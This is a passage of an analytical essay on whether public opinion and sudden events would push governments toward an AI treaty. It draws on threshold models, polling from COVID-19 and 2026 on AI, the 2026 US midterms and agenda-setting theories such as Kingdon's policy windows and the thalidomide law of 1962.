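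Real people don't follow their thresholds so exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the model with a little randomness, so that people sometimes joined too early or held back when their threshold had been reached. This removed most of the unpredictability in the outcome. If the person with threshold 1 is missing, somebody else soon joins too early and the riot continues. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance behaviour could start a movement in a group that had too few instigators, which they suggest may help explain the Arab Spring.

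One missing person is therefore unlikely to decide how a country of 300 million responds to AI. The example suits small groups whose members watch one another closely, such as the leading AI companies. If one of five companies would pause without waiting for the others, and the other four would pause after one, two, three and four companies had done so, respectively, all five pause. If the second company instead waits for two others, only the first pauses. The bell-curve result is more relevant to a whole population because it doesn't depend on any single person.

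A forecaster can rarely use this directly, because nobody knows the thresholds beforehand. But it does rule out the common inference that if most people say they favour limits on AI and hardly anyone acts on it, they must not mean it. Granovetter thought his model was most useful for cases like this, where average preferences strongly favour an action that nobody takes.

### How alarm feeds on itself

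Beliefs can spread much as riots do. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the well-known mental shortcut of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Everyone who talks about a danger makes examples easier for others to recall. Some listeners become convinced and repeat the story. Others keep their doubts to themselves for fear of seeming callous, and their silence makes the danger look better established than it is.

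One example is the American scare of 1989 over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. After a television report linked it to cancer in children, some parents poured apple juice down the sink, and the manufacturer soon withdrew Alar from use on food. Years later, people still disagreed about how large the risk had been.

Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns sometimes help and sometimes do harm. They proposed insulating civil servants more from sudden public demands and creating an accessible database of scientific facts about risks. Forecasts that public alarm will produce an AI treaty rely on the same kind of pressure that Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield officials from.

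### What happened with COVID-19

The "little data" essay's main precedent is the pandemic. It repeats an observation by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the public's attitude to COVID-19 "turned on a dime". The essay gives no figures, but American polls from early 2020 largely support him.

| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that they or their family would be exposed (Gallup) | 36%, 3–16 February | 60%, 2–13 March |
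| A major threat to the health of the US population (Pew Research Center) | 47%, 10–16 March | 66%, 19–24 March |
| Named the virus as the country's most important problem (Gallup) | 13%, 2–13 March | 45%, 1–14 April |

Opinions rarely change this fast. People became more convinced that the virus was dangerous and paid more attention to it, and a forecast based on the February figure would have been badly wrong by mid-March.

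The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. Hardly anyone had an opinion about the virus in January, so these polls show people forming a view of something new rather than changing an old one. By 2026, most people have had years to get used to AI. The virus also threatened Dana and her family within weeks, whereas AGI may seem abstract until very late.

It is also unclear how much of the alarm came before government action. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and many schools closed in the following days. The large jump in Pew's polling came after that. Some people must have concluded that the virus was serious because their governor had closed the schools. This order of events weakens the case that public alarm will push governments to act on AI.

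Concern also rose more among Democrats than among Republicans. In Pew's poll of mid-March, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the population. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, widening the gap from 26 points to 39 while the death toll rose. Attention had faded long before governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025.

### Why opinion usually stays where it is

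The shift in public opinion during COVID-19 is memorable partly because such shifts are rare. For their 1992 book *The Rational Public*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated with identical wording between 1935 and 1990. Answers to more than half of the questions showed no significant change, and many of the changes they did find were under ten percentage points. A forecaster who knew only a question's last result would usually do well to predict roughly the same result again.

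This is consistent with Converse, because the total can stay steady while individuals' answers are erratic. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 400 firmly support a law, 200 firmly oppose it and 400 toss a coin whenever a pollster calls. About 200 people will change their answer from one poll to the next, but their changes will mostly cancel out, so support will stay close to 60%.

They cancel out only while nothing pushes them all in the same direction. If an accident led all 400 to favour the law, support would jump to 80%. Decades of steady polls therefore can't show how many people would change their minds under pressure. Page and Shapiro found that opinion on foreign policy tended to change more abruptly than opinion on domestic policy, usually in response to events. AI may resemble foreign policy, since most voters know about it only through the news and a single event can dominate what they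 hear.

Even when alarm does lead to policy, it tends to weaken afterwards. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 paper. His idea is that people's demand for more of a policy, R, is the difference between the level they want, P*, and the level they think they have, P:

R = P* − P.

Public support for more regulation of AI may be high now partly because there is so little regulation, and it could drop after the first serious law. An alarmed public might therefore be satisfied by a law much too weak to reduce the danger. Suppose the average voter wants AI rules of strictness 6 on a ten-point scale and thinks they are currently at 2. The demand for stricter rules is the difference, 4. If the government moves to 5, the demand drops to 1, although voters' opinion of AI hasn't changed. If it moves to 8, voters will want some of the rules repealed.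 Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending, where support for spending more tended to fall after spending had risen.

Political parties can divide public opinion, and climate change is the usual example. In Gallup's 1997 polls, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Scientists had become more confident in those eleven years, but the average American's view had moved only modestly because the two parties had moved in opposite directions. Pew then found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009.

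Zaller's theory explains both patterns. When leaders of all parties give the same message, people who follow politics tend to accept it, whatever their party. When the leaders disagree, people accept what fits their side and discount the rest, so more news can push their opinions further apart. Party loyalty strongly affects which messages people accept. In Converse's interviews, it was far more stable over time than any opinion on policy.

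The "little data" essayist shares this worry, and says in the essay's comments that becoming "a political football" ruined sensible discussion of climate change. One commenter predicts that Republicans will come to favour faster AI development and Democrats will favour safety. The essayist is unwilling to link extinction risk to more everyday complaints about AI if doing so would deepen the party split, even if it would help to slow AI down.

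If AI does split the parties, a warning event could change politics greatly while leaving average concern almost unchanged. One party might take up the danger as its cause and pass laws when in power, which the other might then repeal. This would make an international agreement harder to keep, since a treaty usually has to outlast several governments.

### Predicting that nobody will react

Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters conclude too readily that people will do nothing about AI until it is too late, even though the stability of opinion might suggest this. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he writes that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, an error he calls "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to head off a bloody revolution.

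Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a famine" may mean that there will be one unless somebody acts, and a prediction can fail to come true because it frightened people into acting.

Schubert's examples don't all support him equally well. Programmers worked hard to fix the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000, and little went wrong. But little went wrong in countries that had made far less effort either, so it is hard to know how large a disaster the programmers averted. Readers replied with cases in which people did sleepwalk, such as the outbreak of the First World War, the half-empty lifeboats of the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008. One reader pointed out that neither list settles anything without a representative sample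 of warnings and their outcomes, which nobody in the discussion had.

Schubert later added conditions under which he would expect people to sleepwalk after all:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to respond.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or people can't easily observe it coming.
- People can see it, but voters care more about other things.
- Those who could prevent it are in conflict, or each hopes that the others will bear the cost.
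- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

Most of this list could describe AGI. Experts disagree about whether the danger is real, voters rank it low, the leading companies and countries are rivals, and nobody knows how to make a much smarter system reliably safe. Whether AGI would also arrive too fast is in dispute. Schubert named AGI as a possible example of a danger that people can't easily observe. His argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who assumes that governments will watch a disaster approach and do nothing, but a much weaker reason to expect them to act in time on AGI. Schubert warns that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves, if they persuade people to stop working on the problem.

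### When a poll today is worth something

Present opinion should predict later opinion fairly well when people already know the subject from experience, the parties have taken sides, and no large event happens in between. It should also predict broad attitudes better than how many people will protest or change their vote, because those choices depend on what others do. A forecaster could learn a lot by asking Dana's brother and his neighbours now about the data centre next to his farm. They know what the building would look like, they have heard each other at the council meetings, and next year they will probably want much the same thing.

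Present opinion on a treaty to halt superintelligence is a weak guide to later opinion because few people have thought about the question, superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and political parties could still come to support or oppose a treaty. If a poll found 30% in favour, support could still fall to 15% or rise to 70% after a serious incident, depending on what happened and which politicians spoke first.

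This uncertainty doesn't make a rise in concern more likely than a fall. If answers about today's AI contain little information about AGI, we can't infer future indifference from comforting polls or future alarm from worried ones. People might get used to AGI, enjoy using it and depend on it for their jobs. The prediction that opinion will turn against AGI also depends on people being frightened when they see it, and the essay offers little evidence for this beyond some conversations and the example of a virus.

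## What polls and elections show about concern over AI

Polls can help show whether the spread of AI agents has frightened people. The longest American series with nearly constant wording is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited. That share rose to 52% by summer 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every poll up to June 2026.

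The one large jump came in the months when ChatGPT spread and prominent researchers signed public warnings about human extinction. The figure hardly changed during the three years in which chatbots turned into agents. That counts somewhat against the "little data" essay's idea that people become alarmed once they see a machine act on its own. But many of the people Pew asked have probably never used an agent, and the phrase "daily life" may make them think of customer service rather than machines with goals.

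Pew's June poll also came before most of the public could have heard that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which made the news in July.

### After the break-ins

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. Concern stayed level even though many people had followed the news. In a September poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of adults had followed reports that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

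Government Technology gives 58% for what appears to be the same August 2025 poll, but that is the share of all adults, not of registered voters, so comparing it with figures for registered voters can produce a false rise. The belief also predates AI agents. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of adults in May 2023 thought AI could threaten civilisation.

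People may have become more worried even though the result stayed flat. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 2% last year and puts it at 20% now might say both times that AI "could" endanger humankind. The question shows increased worry only when someone moves from no to yes, and most of the easily persuaded had probably said yes by 2023.

Answers to other repeated poll questions have shifted somewhat. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, though a change that small could be chance in a sample of 1,277. Opposition to data centres, the large computer facilities that AI runs on, has grown more clearly. In a Quinnipiac University poll covered by Tech and Business' *55% of Americans Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, 65% of people opposed having one in their community. In late September,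 Quinnipiac found 72% opposed, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

| Question, in the same or nearly the same words | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, adults) | 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in summer 2023, 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 | 52%, 22–28 June 2026 (3,488 people) |
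| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew, adults) | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, 22–28 June 2026 (3,488 people) |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters) | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, poll ending 5 October 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, poll ending 20 September 2026 (1,277 people) |
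| Against an AI data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, earlier in 2026 | 72%, 24–27 September 2026 (1,202 people) |

General unease about AI has been level for three years. Worries about jobs and buildings have grown, and both are easier to picture than a loss of control over AI.

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Without an earlier poll that used the same wording, we can't tell how much of this concern came from the summer's incidents.

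### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

Many voters resemble Dana, the nurse who thinks AI could be a catastrophe but cares more about housing. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

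If voters making up 25 of those 27 percentage points did not put AI in their top two issues, only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and treated AI as a priority. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the remaining 73% of voters, 5 to 6% named AI, or about 4% of all voters. Rounding makes these figures rough, but people who think AI will probably end humanity seem barely more likely than others to call it a top issue. Most voters who named AI did not expect extinction, so they must have had other reasons.

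Some of these people probably don't believe it in a way that would affect what they do, and just picked an answer to a strange question, as Converse's respondents did on housing and electric power. Others may believe it but not see how to vote on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Dana could rank AI first and still not know which candidate would handle it better.

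Persuading more people that AI is dangerous may therefore do little by itself. If the share of people who fear extinction from AI rose from 27% to 54%, and the same small fraction of them made AI a priority, the share who did both would rise from about 2% to about 4%. To have a larger effect, a warning event would also have to raise the fraction of fearful people who make AI a priority.

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI ranked well below the cost of living however pollsters asked. When Ipsos (2026) asked in August for the country's most important problem, 22% chose the economy and jobs, and AI did not appear among the answers, though that may only reflect how Ipsos grouped the replies. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important for their vote, and 84% included the cost of living, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Pew Research Center's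 *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranks AI eleventh of sixteen issues, with 44% of registered voters calling it very important, three points more than for environment and climate policy, despite decades of campaigning on the latter.

### Where the parties differ

Republicans and Democrats disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how important it is. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. But 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. Pew found that 54% of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

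That is a 20-point gap, compared with 51 points on environment and climate policy. So the commenter who predicted that Democrats would take up safety and Republicans would favour speed has been partly right so far. But although President Trump opposes slowing AI down, 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, as did 80% of Democrats.

Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how important they consider AI may reflect who is in power. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between 2022 and 2026. Over the same period, the share of Democratic voters calling the economy very important rose from 65% to 88%, while the share of Republican voters fell from 92% to 82%. People seem to find a problem more pressing when the other party holds the presidency. If a Democratic president were promoting AI, Republicans might become the more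 alarmed party.

Quinnipiac asked more directly about votes, and around seven in ten people said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. But respondents could agree without giving up anything else they wanted. In an election, a voter also has to accept the candidate's positions on abortion, taxes and immigration.

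### What voters did in November

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterms, and most of the evidence suggests that this was because of prices. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows*, 2026). About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called AI a crucial factor in their vote.

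Voters went against data centre development in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures counted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of such projects. These results overstate how uniform opinion is across the country, because a town votes on data centres only once somebody there is already fighting about them, and more than half of the votes were held in Ohio. But the result is still very lopsided, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

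It is much harder to show that AI decided who won office. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres, but voters that year also blamed the president's party for inflation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters" on the magazine's own scorecard. That means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which might well have been high too. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores.

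CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, and that they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* recounts that an investment analyst told Reuters the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the CBS finding makes that hard to believe.

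Estimates of how many voters cared about AI nevertheless run from almost nobody to more than half.

| What people had to say about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It drove their vote | Cygnal, a Republican firm, after the election | 1% |
| It was one of their two top issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| It was a "crucial" factor | AP Voter Poll | About 25% |
| It was among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026 | 35% |
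| It was "very important" to their vote | Pew, published 8 October 2026 | 44% |
| AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor | NBC exit poll | 56% |

Few people pick AI when a poll makes them choose between issues, but many call it important when they can rate each issue separately. Forced choices are probably the better guide to how people vote for Congress. Separate ratings are closer to a local ballot measure, where people can vote against a data centre without giving up anything else they want. Both kinds of poll can be accurate, so a forecast that "AI will be a major election issue" could be judged true or false depending on which kind is used.

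Politicians can respond to an issue even when it changes few votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, noted that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their private polling. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by Silicon Valley investors, started in 2025 with about $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that such groups struggled to turn their money into victories.

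Congressional staff had judged voters' priorities quite well months earlier. In an April survey of senior staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% expected inflation to be among voters' top three issues and 6% expected AI or data centres to be. A legislator whose advisers believe this has little electoral reason to spend time on an AI treaty.

### Bills, jobs and machines

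People who oppose data centres mostly talk about electricity bills, water and noise, which are connected to AI only because AI companies use the buildings. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after running ads that called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data centre than about living costs.

But Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, also heard focus groups call data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some participants wondered whether the buildings were for surveillance. Mamo thought the voters he met were angry at losing control over a world that was changing too fast. Persily believes that broader anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres. If so, people are partly using local fights over data centres to express fears that they can't vote on in any other way.

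Fear for jobs is even more widespread. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI, with little difference by age, sex or education. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

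A government could satisfy these voters by capping electricity prices, restricting data centres and paying for retraining. None of these measures would make AI systems easier to control, although restricting data centres might slow development a little if companies couldn't build them elsewhere. These voters' concerns therefore put only indirect pressure on governments to address the danger that treaty advocates worry about.

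### How wording and sponsors move the numbers

Poll results on AI risk depend heavily on the statement people are asked to judge. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to Government Technology, 67% feared that AI would have uncontrollable consequences, 58% feared that it could risk the future of humankind, and 47% said it was bad for humanity. When The Argument asked whether extinction was *likely*, 27% said it was. A writer could therefore cite a reputable poll for or against the claim that most Americans fear an AI catastrophe.

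Poll results also depend on how easily respondents can say they are unsure. In an undated survey by Navigator Research, 36% supported a data centre in their community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only about 7% had no opinion. Attitudes to data centres probably hardened between the two surveys, since opposition in Quinnipiac's own polling rose during 2026, but Navigator may also have made it easier for people to say they had no view.

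Polls tend to find public support for what their sponsors want. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between a data centre built with AI guardrails and one built under no rules. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 74% chose the one with guardrails and 6% the one without, and that large majorities of both parties would accept a local data centre with guardrails. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, by the environmental group Climate Power, found that voters supported data centres running on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16.

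Both groups may have polled fairly. Each asked people about a data centre with one objection removed, and people liked it better. But the AI Policy Institute's result doesn't show that opposition to data centres is really about AI safety, just as Climate Power's doesn't show that it is really about carbon.

Experiments give clearer evidence of how messages affect people, because researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people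 more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

At least for individual readers, this answers critics who say that talk of extinction crowds out attention to today's problems. It is less useful to campaigners as evidence about politics, because concern after reading a headline is closer to belief than to salience, and campaigners already have the public's belief.

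### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about it. The United States and Italy had the highest shares, at about 50%, while South Korea's was 16%. South Koreans use a lot of advanced technology, so familiarity with it doesn't seem to cause alarm by itself.

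China was not among those countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that did include it, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, and some people there may be careful about criticising a technology their government promotes. The question was also about products and services, and someone who likes using an AI tutor might still want strict limits on systems that nobody can switch off.

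Even if the true gap is half as large, the American and Chinese publics would have very different views of AI going into a warning event. American leaders might face voters who had wanted a slowdown for years, while Chinese leaders would be under less public pressure to accept one.

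## How a sudden event changes what governments attend to

Governments, like voters, can deal with only a few problems at a time. Most problems stay with specialists, even some that everybody calls serious, but occasionally one comes to dominate the news and the legislature within days. Political scientists have studied these jumps in attention for more than fifty years, mostly through domestic issues such as pollution, drug safety and earthquakes. They disagree about what causes these jumps, which matters for predicting what governments would do after an AI accident.

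### The issue-attention cycle

The oldest of the main theories is also the most pessimistic about how long attention lasts. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time, and then fades from public attention while still largely unsolved. Americans had recently become enthusiastic about the environment, and Downs thought their enthusiasm had grown much faster than the environment had changed.

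At the start of the cycle Downs describes, some experts are worried but the public isn't. Dramatic events then alarm people, who also become confident that society can solve the problem quickly. They lose this confidence when they learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Smog, for example, comes partly from cars that people want to keep driving. Some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject or get bored with it, and by then another problem is usually attracting attention. If an AI failure shut down the records at Dana's hospital, she might want strict limits on AI that week, but want them less after learning that they would also take away the tool that writes up her notes.

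Downs expected the stages to come in almost the same order every time but said their length varies, so his theory predicts their order but not their timing. He also thought that only some problems go through the cycle, usually ones that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. AI fits this description only partly. Companies and users benefit from it, and few people have yet suffered because a system escaped control. But new AI systems keep making news, so people may not get bored with AI as quickly as they did with poverty or bad public transport.

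Downs offered no statistics. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Downs had expected activity to stay above its earlier level, because agencies that a government sets up during the alarm usually outlive it.

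Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four others activity peaked in the following decade. This is some evidence that governments respond to public concern, but decades are a coarse measure, because a new agency could open eight years after the public lost interest and still count as simultaneous.

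They found a more serious gap in the theory. Downs didn't make clear whether governments act before or after people realise what a solution costs. If Congress created an AI inspectorate in the first month of alarm, the inspectors would still have jobs and a budget when the public lost interest. If it held a year of hearings first, people might learn the cost before the inspectorate existed.

### Three streams and a window

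John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains how a government can act before attention fades. He based it on 247 interviews conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide. Kingdon describes three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

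Large change becomes possible when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. Someone still has to connect the problem to the proposal while the window is open. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, who has often had the same proposal for a long time and been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

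A disaster can unexpectedly create an opportunity to change policy. Other opportunities come on a schedule, such as after an election or when an existing law is about to expire, so forecasters can know their timing in advance.

It is hard to recognise a window before anyone has used it. *John W. Kingdon*, a chapter on the book, describes windows and the joining of the streams as potentially the book's most theoretically difficult parts. If Congress passes a law, we can always say afterwards that a window was open, and if it doesn't, we can say that the window was closed or that nobody used it well. The theory is therefore more useful if a forecaster writes down beforehand which proposal exists, who would promote it and what opposition it faces.

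### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 shows how the streams can come together. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee announced in 1959 that he would turn to the drug industry, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*. He cared mainly about prices. Wilkening (2021) describes him as a crusader for consumers who had already taken on monopolies in steel, cars and banking, and thought medicines cost far too much. By 1961 he had a bill that would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and, after a few years, license their patents to competitors. Industry lobbying held it up, according to Capital & Main. In June 1962 a Senate committee removed much of what he wanted from the bill.

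By then, thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had already harmed at least 10,000 children in Europe. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects. Most Americans escaped harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing to approve it. For about eight months after the withdrawal, the news from Europe did little to advance Kefauver's bill.

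In July 1962, Kefauver drew the press's attention to thalidomide to revive the bill. On 15 July the *Washington Post* published a front-page story by Morton Mintz that presented Kelsey as a heroine who had prevented an American tragedy. The public also learned that the company seeking approval had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for trials. The Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared.

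There was little time to spare, because Congress adjourned three days later and any unfinished bill would have had to start again in January. On 22 October Kennedy told the country that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Few people were paying attention to medicines after that, and Kefauver died the following summer.

The new law required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, not just that it is safe, as the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the old law had been enough for Kelsey to keep it off the market. Other parts of the new law, such as stricter control of drug trials, addressed what had gone wrong much more directly. The law did not include Kefauver's plan to license patents.

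The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass much of an existing bill, including parts that had little to do with thalidomide, but not the part that would have done most to lower drug prices. A forecaster who had known in June 1962 that a drug scandal was coming could have learned much about the resulting law by reading the bills already in Congress.

The birth defects became an issue in American politics that July partly because Kefauver helped publicise them, which makes it hard to treat the event as an outside shock. This is also a single case that people remember because a law passed, so we can't tell from it how often a ready bill and a frightening story fail to produce a law.

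### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and interested companies usually controls a policy area and shares a view of what it is about. Those in charge of American pesticide policy once saw pesticides mainly as a way to produce more food, so environmental damage seemed irrelevant. The group can deal with occasional complaints with small adjustments. But if many outsiders start to pay attention, they may see the subject differently, for example by thinking of pesticides as poisons rather than as a way to produce food. Other committees, courts and newspapers then take an interest, which draws in still more outsiders, and the original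 group loses control.

In the lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) summarises the theory as saying that more attention to an issue brings more negative attention, and that a focusing event, such as a disaster, is sometimes but not always the trigger.

The theory predicts many years of little change and a few of very large change. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found this pattern in US federal budgets, where most annual changes were small but huge ones were more common than they would be under a bell curve. Someone who predicts next year's AI policy from the last few quiet years will therefore usually be right but will occasionally miss a very large change.

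The theory suggests that sudden shifts will happen, but it is of limited help in predicting when. It also doesn't predict the direction of change. A wave of enthusiasm can lead a government to create new agencies and budgets to promote an industry, much as South Korea did for AI after AlphaGo's victory.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to understand why some disasters change policy more than others. His slides describe a model in which attention depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the disaster is felt, how many people mobilise to speak about it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

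The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. California passed law after law on earthquakes, and Birkland links most of them to a particular one.

| Earthquake | What California did afterwards |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Safer school buildings (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Limits on building near faults (1972), safer hospitals (1973), a Seismic Safety Commission (1975) |
| Coalinga, 1983 | A law on unreinforced masonry buildings (1986) |
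| Mexico City, 1985 | A state programme to reduce earthquake hazards (1986) |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Borrowing to strengthen public buildings, and hazard mapping (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | A programme to strengthen hospitals (1994) |

A disaster elsewhere can change what a government attends to if people at home are ready to learn from it. The Mexico City earthquake had this effect in California, although it caused no damage there.

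Birkland knew of only one hurricane with comparable influence on state policy, Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992. It revealed shoddy construction, poorly enforced building codes and insurers who could not easily bear such losses. Florida changed its building code and set up a catastrophe fund, but its $10-million-a-year programme to reduce hurricane damage did not begin until 1999. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004.

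Birkland attributes much of the difference to expertise. Seismologists and engineers had been organising since 1906, when the San Francisco earthquake led to the founding of the Seismological Society of America, and they kept pressing for a national programme. The professional community working on hurricanes was much smaller. When Congress held hearings that were not about a particular disaster, earthquake witnesses mostly discussed the national programme, while hurricane witnesses still mostly discussed relief payments.

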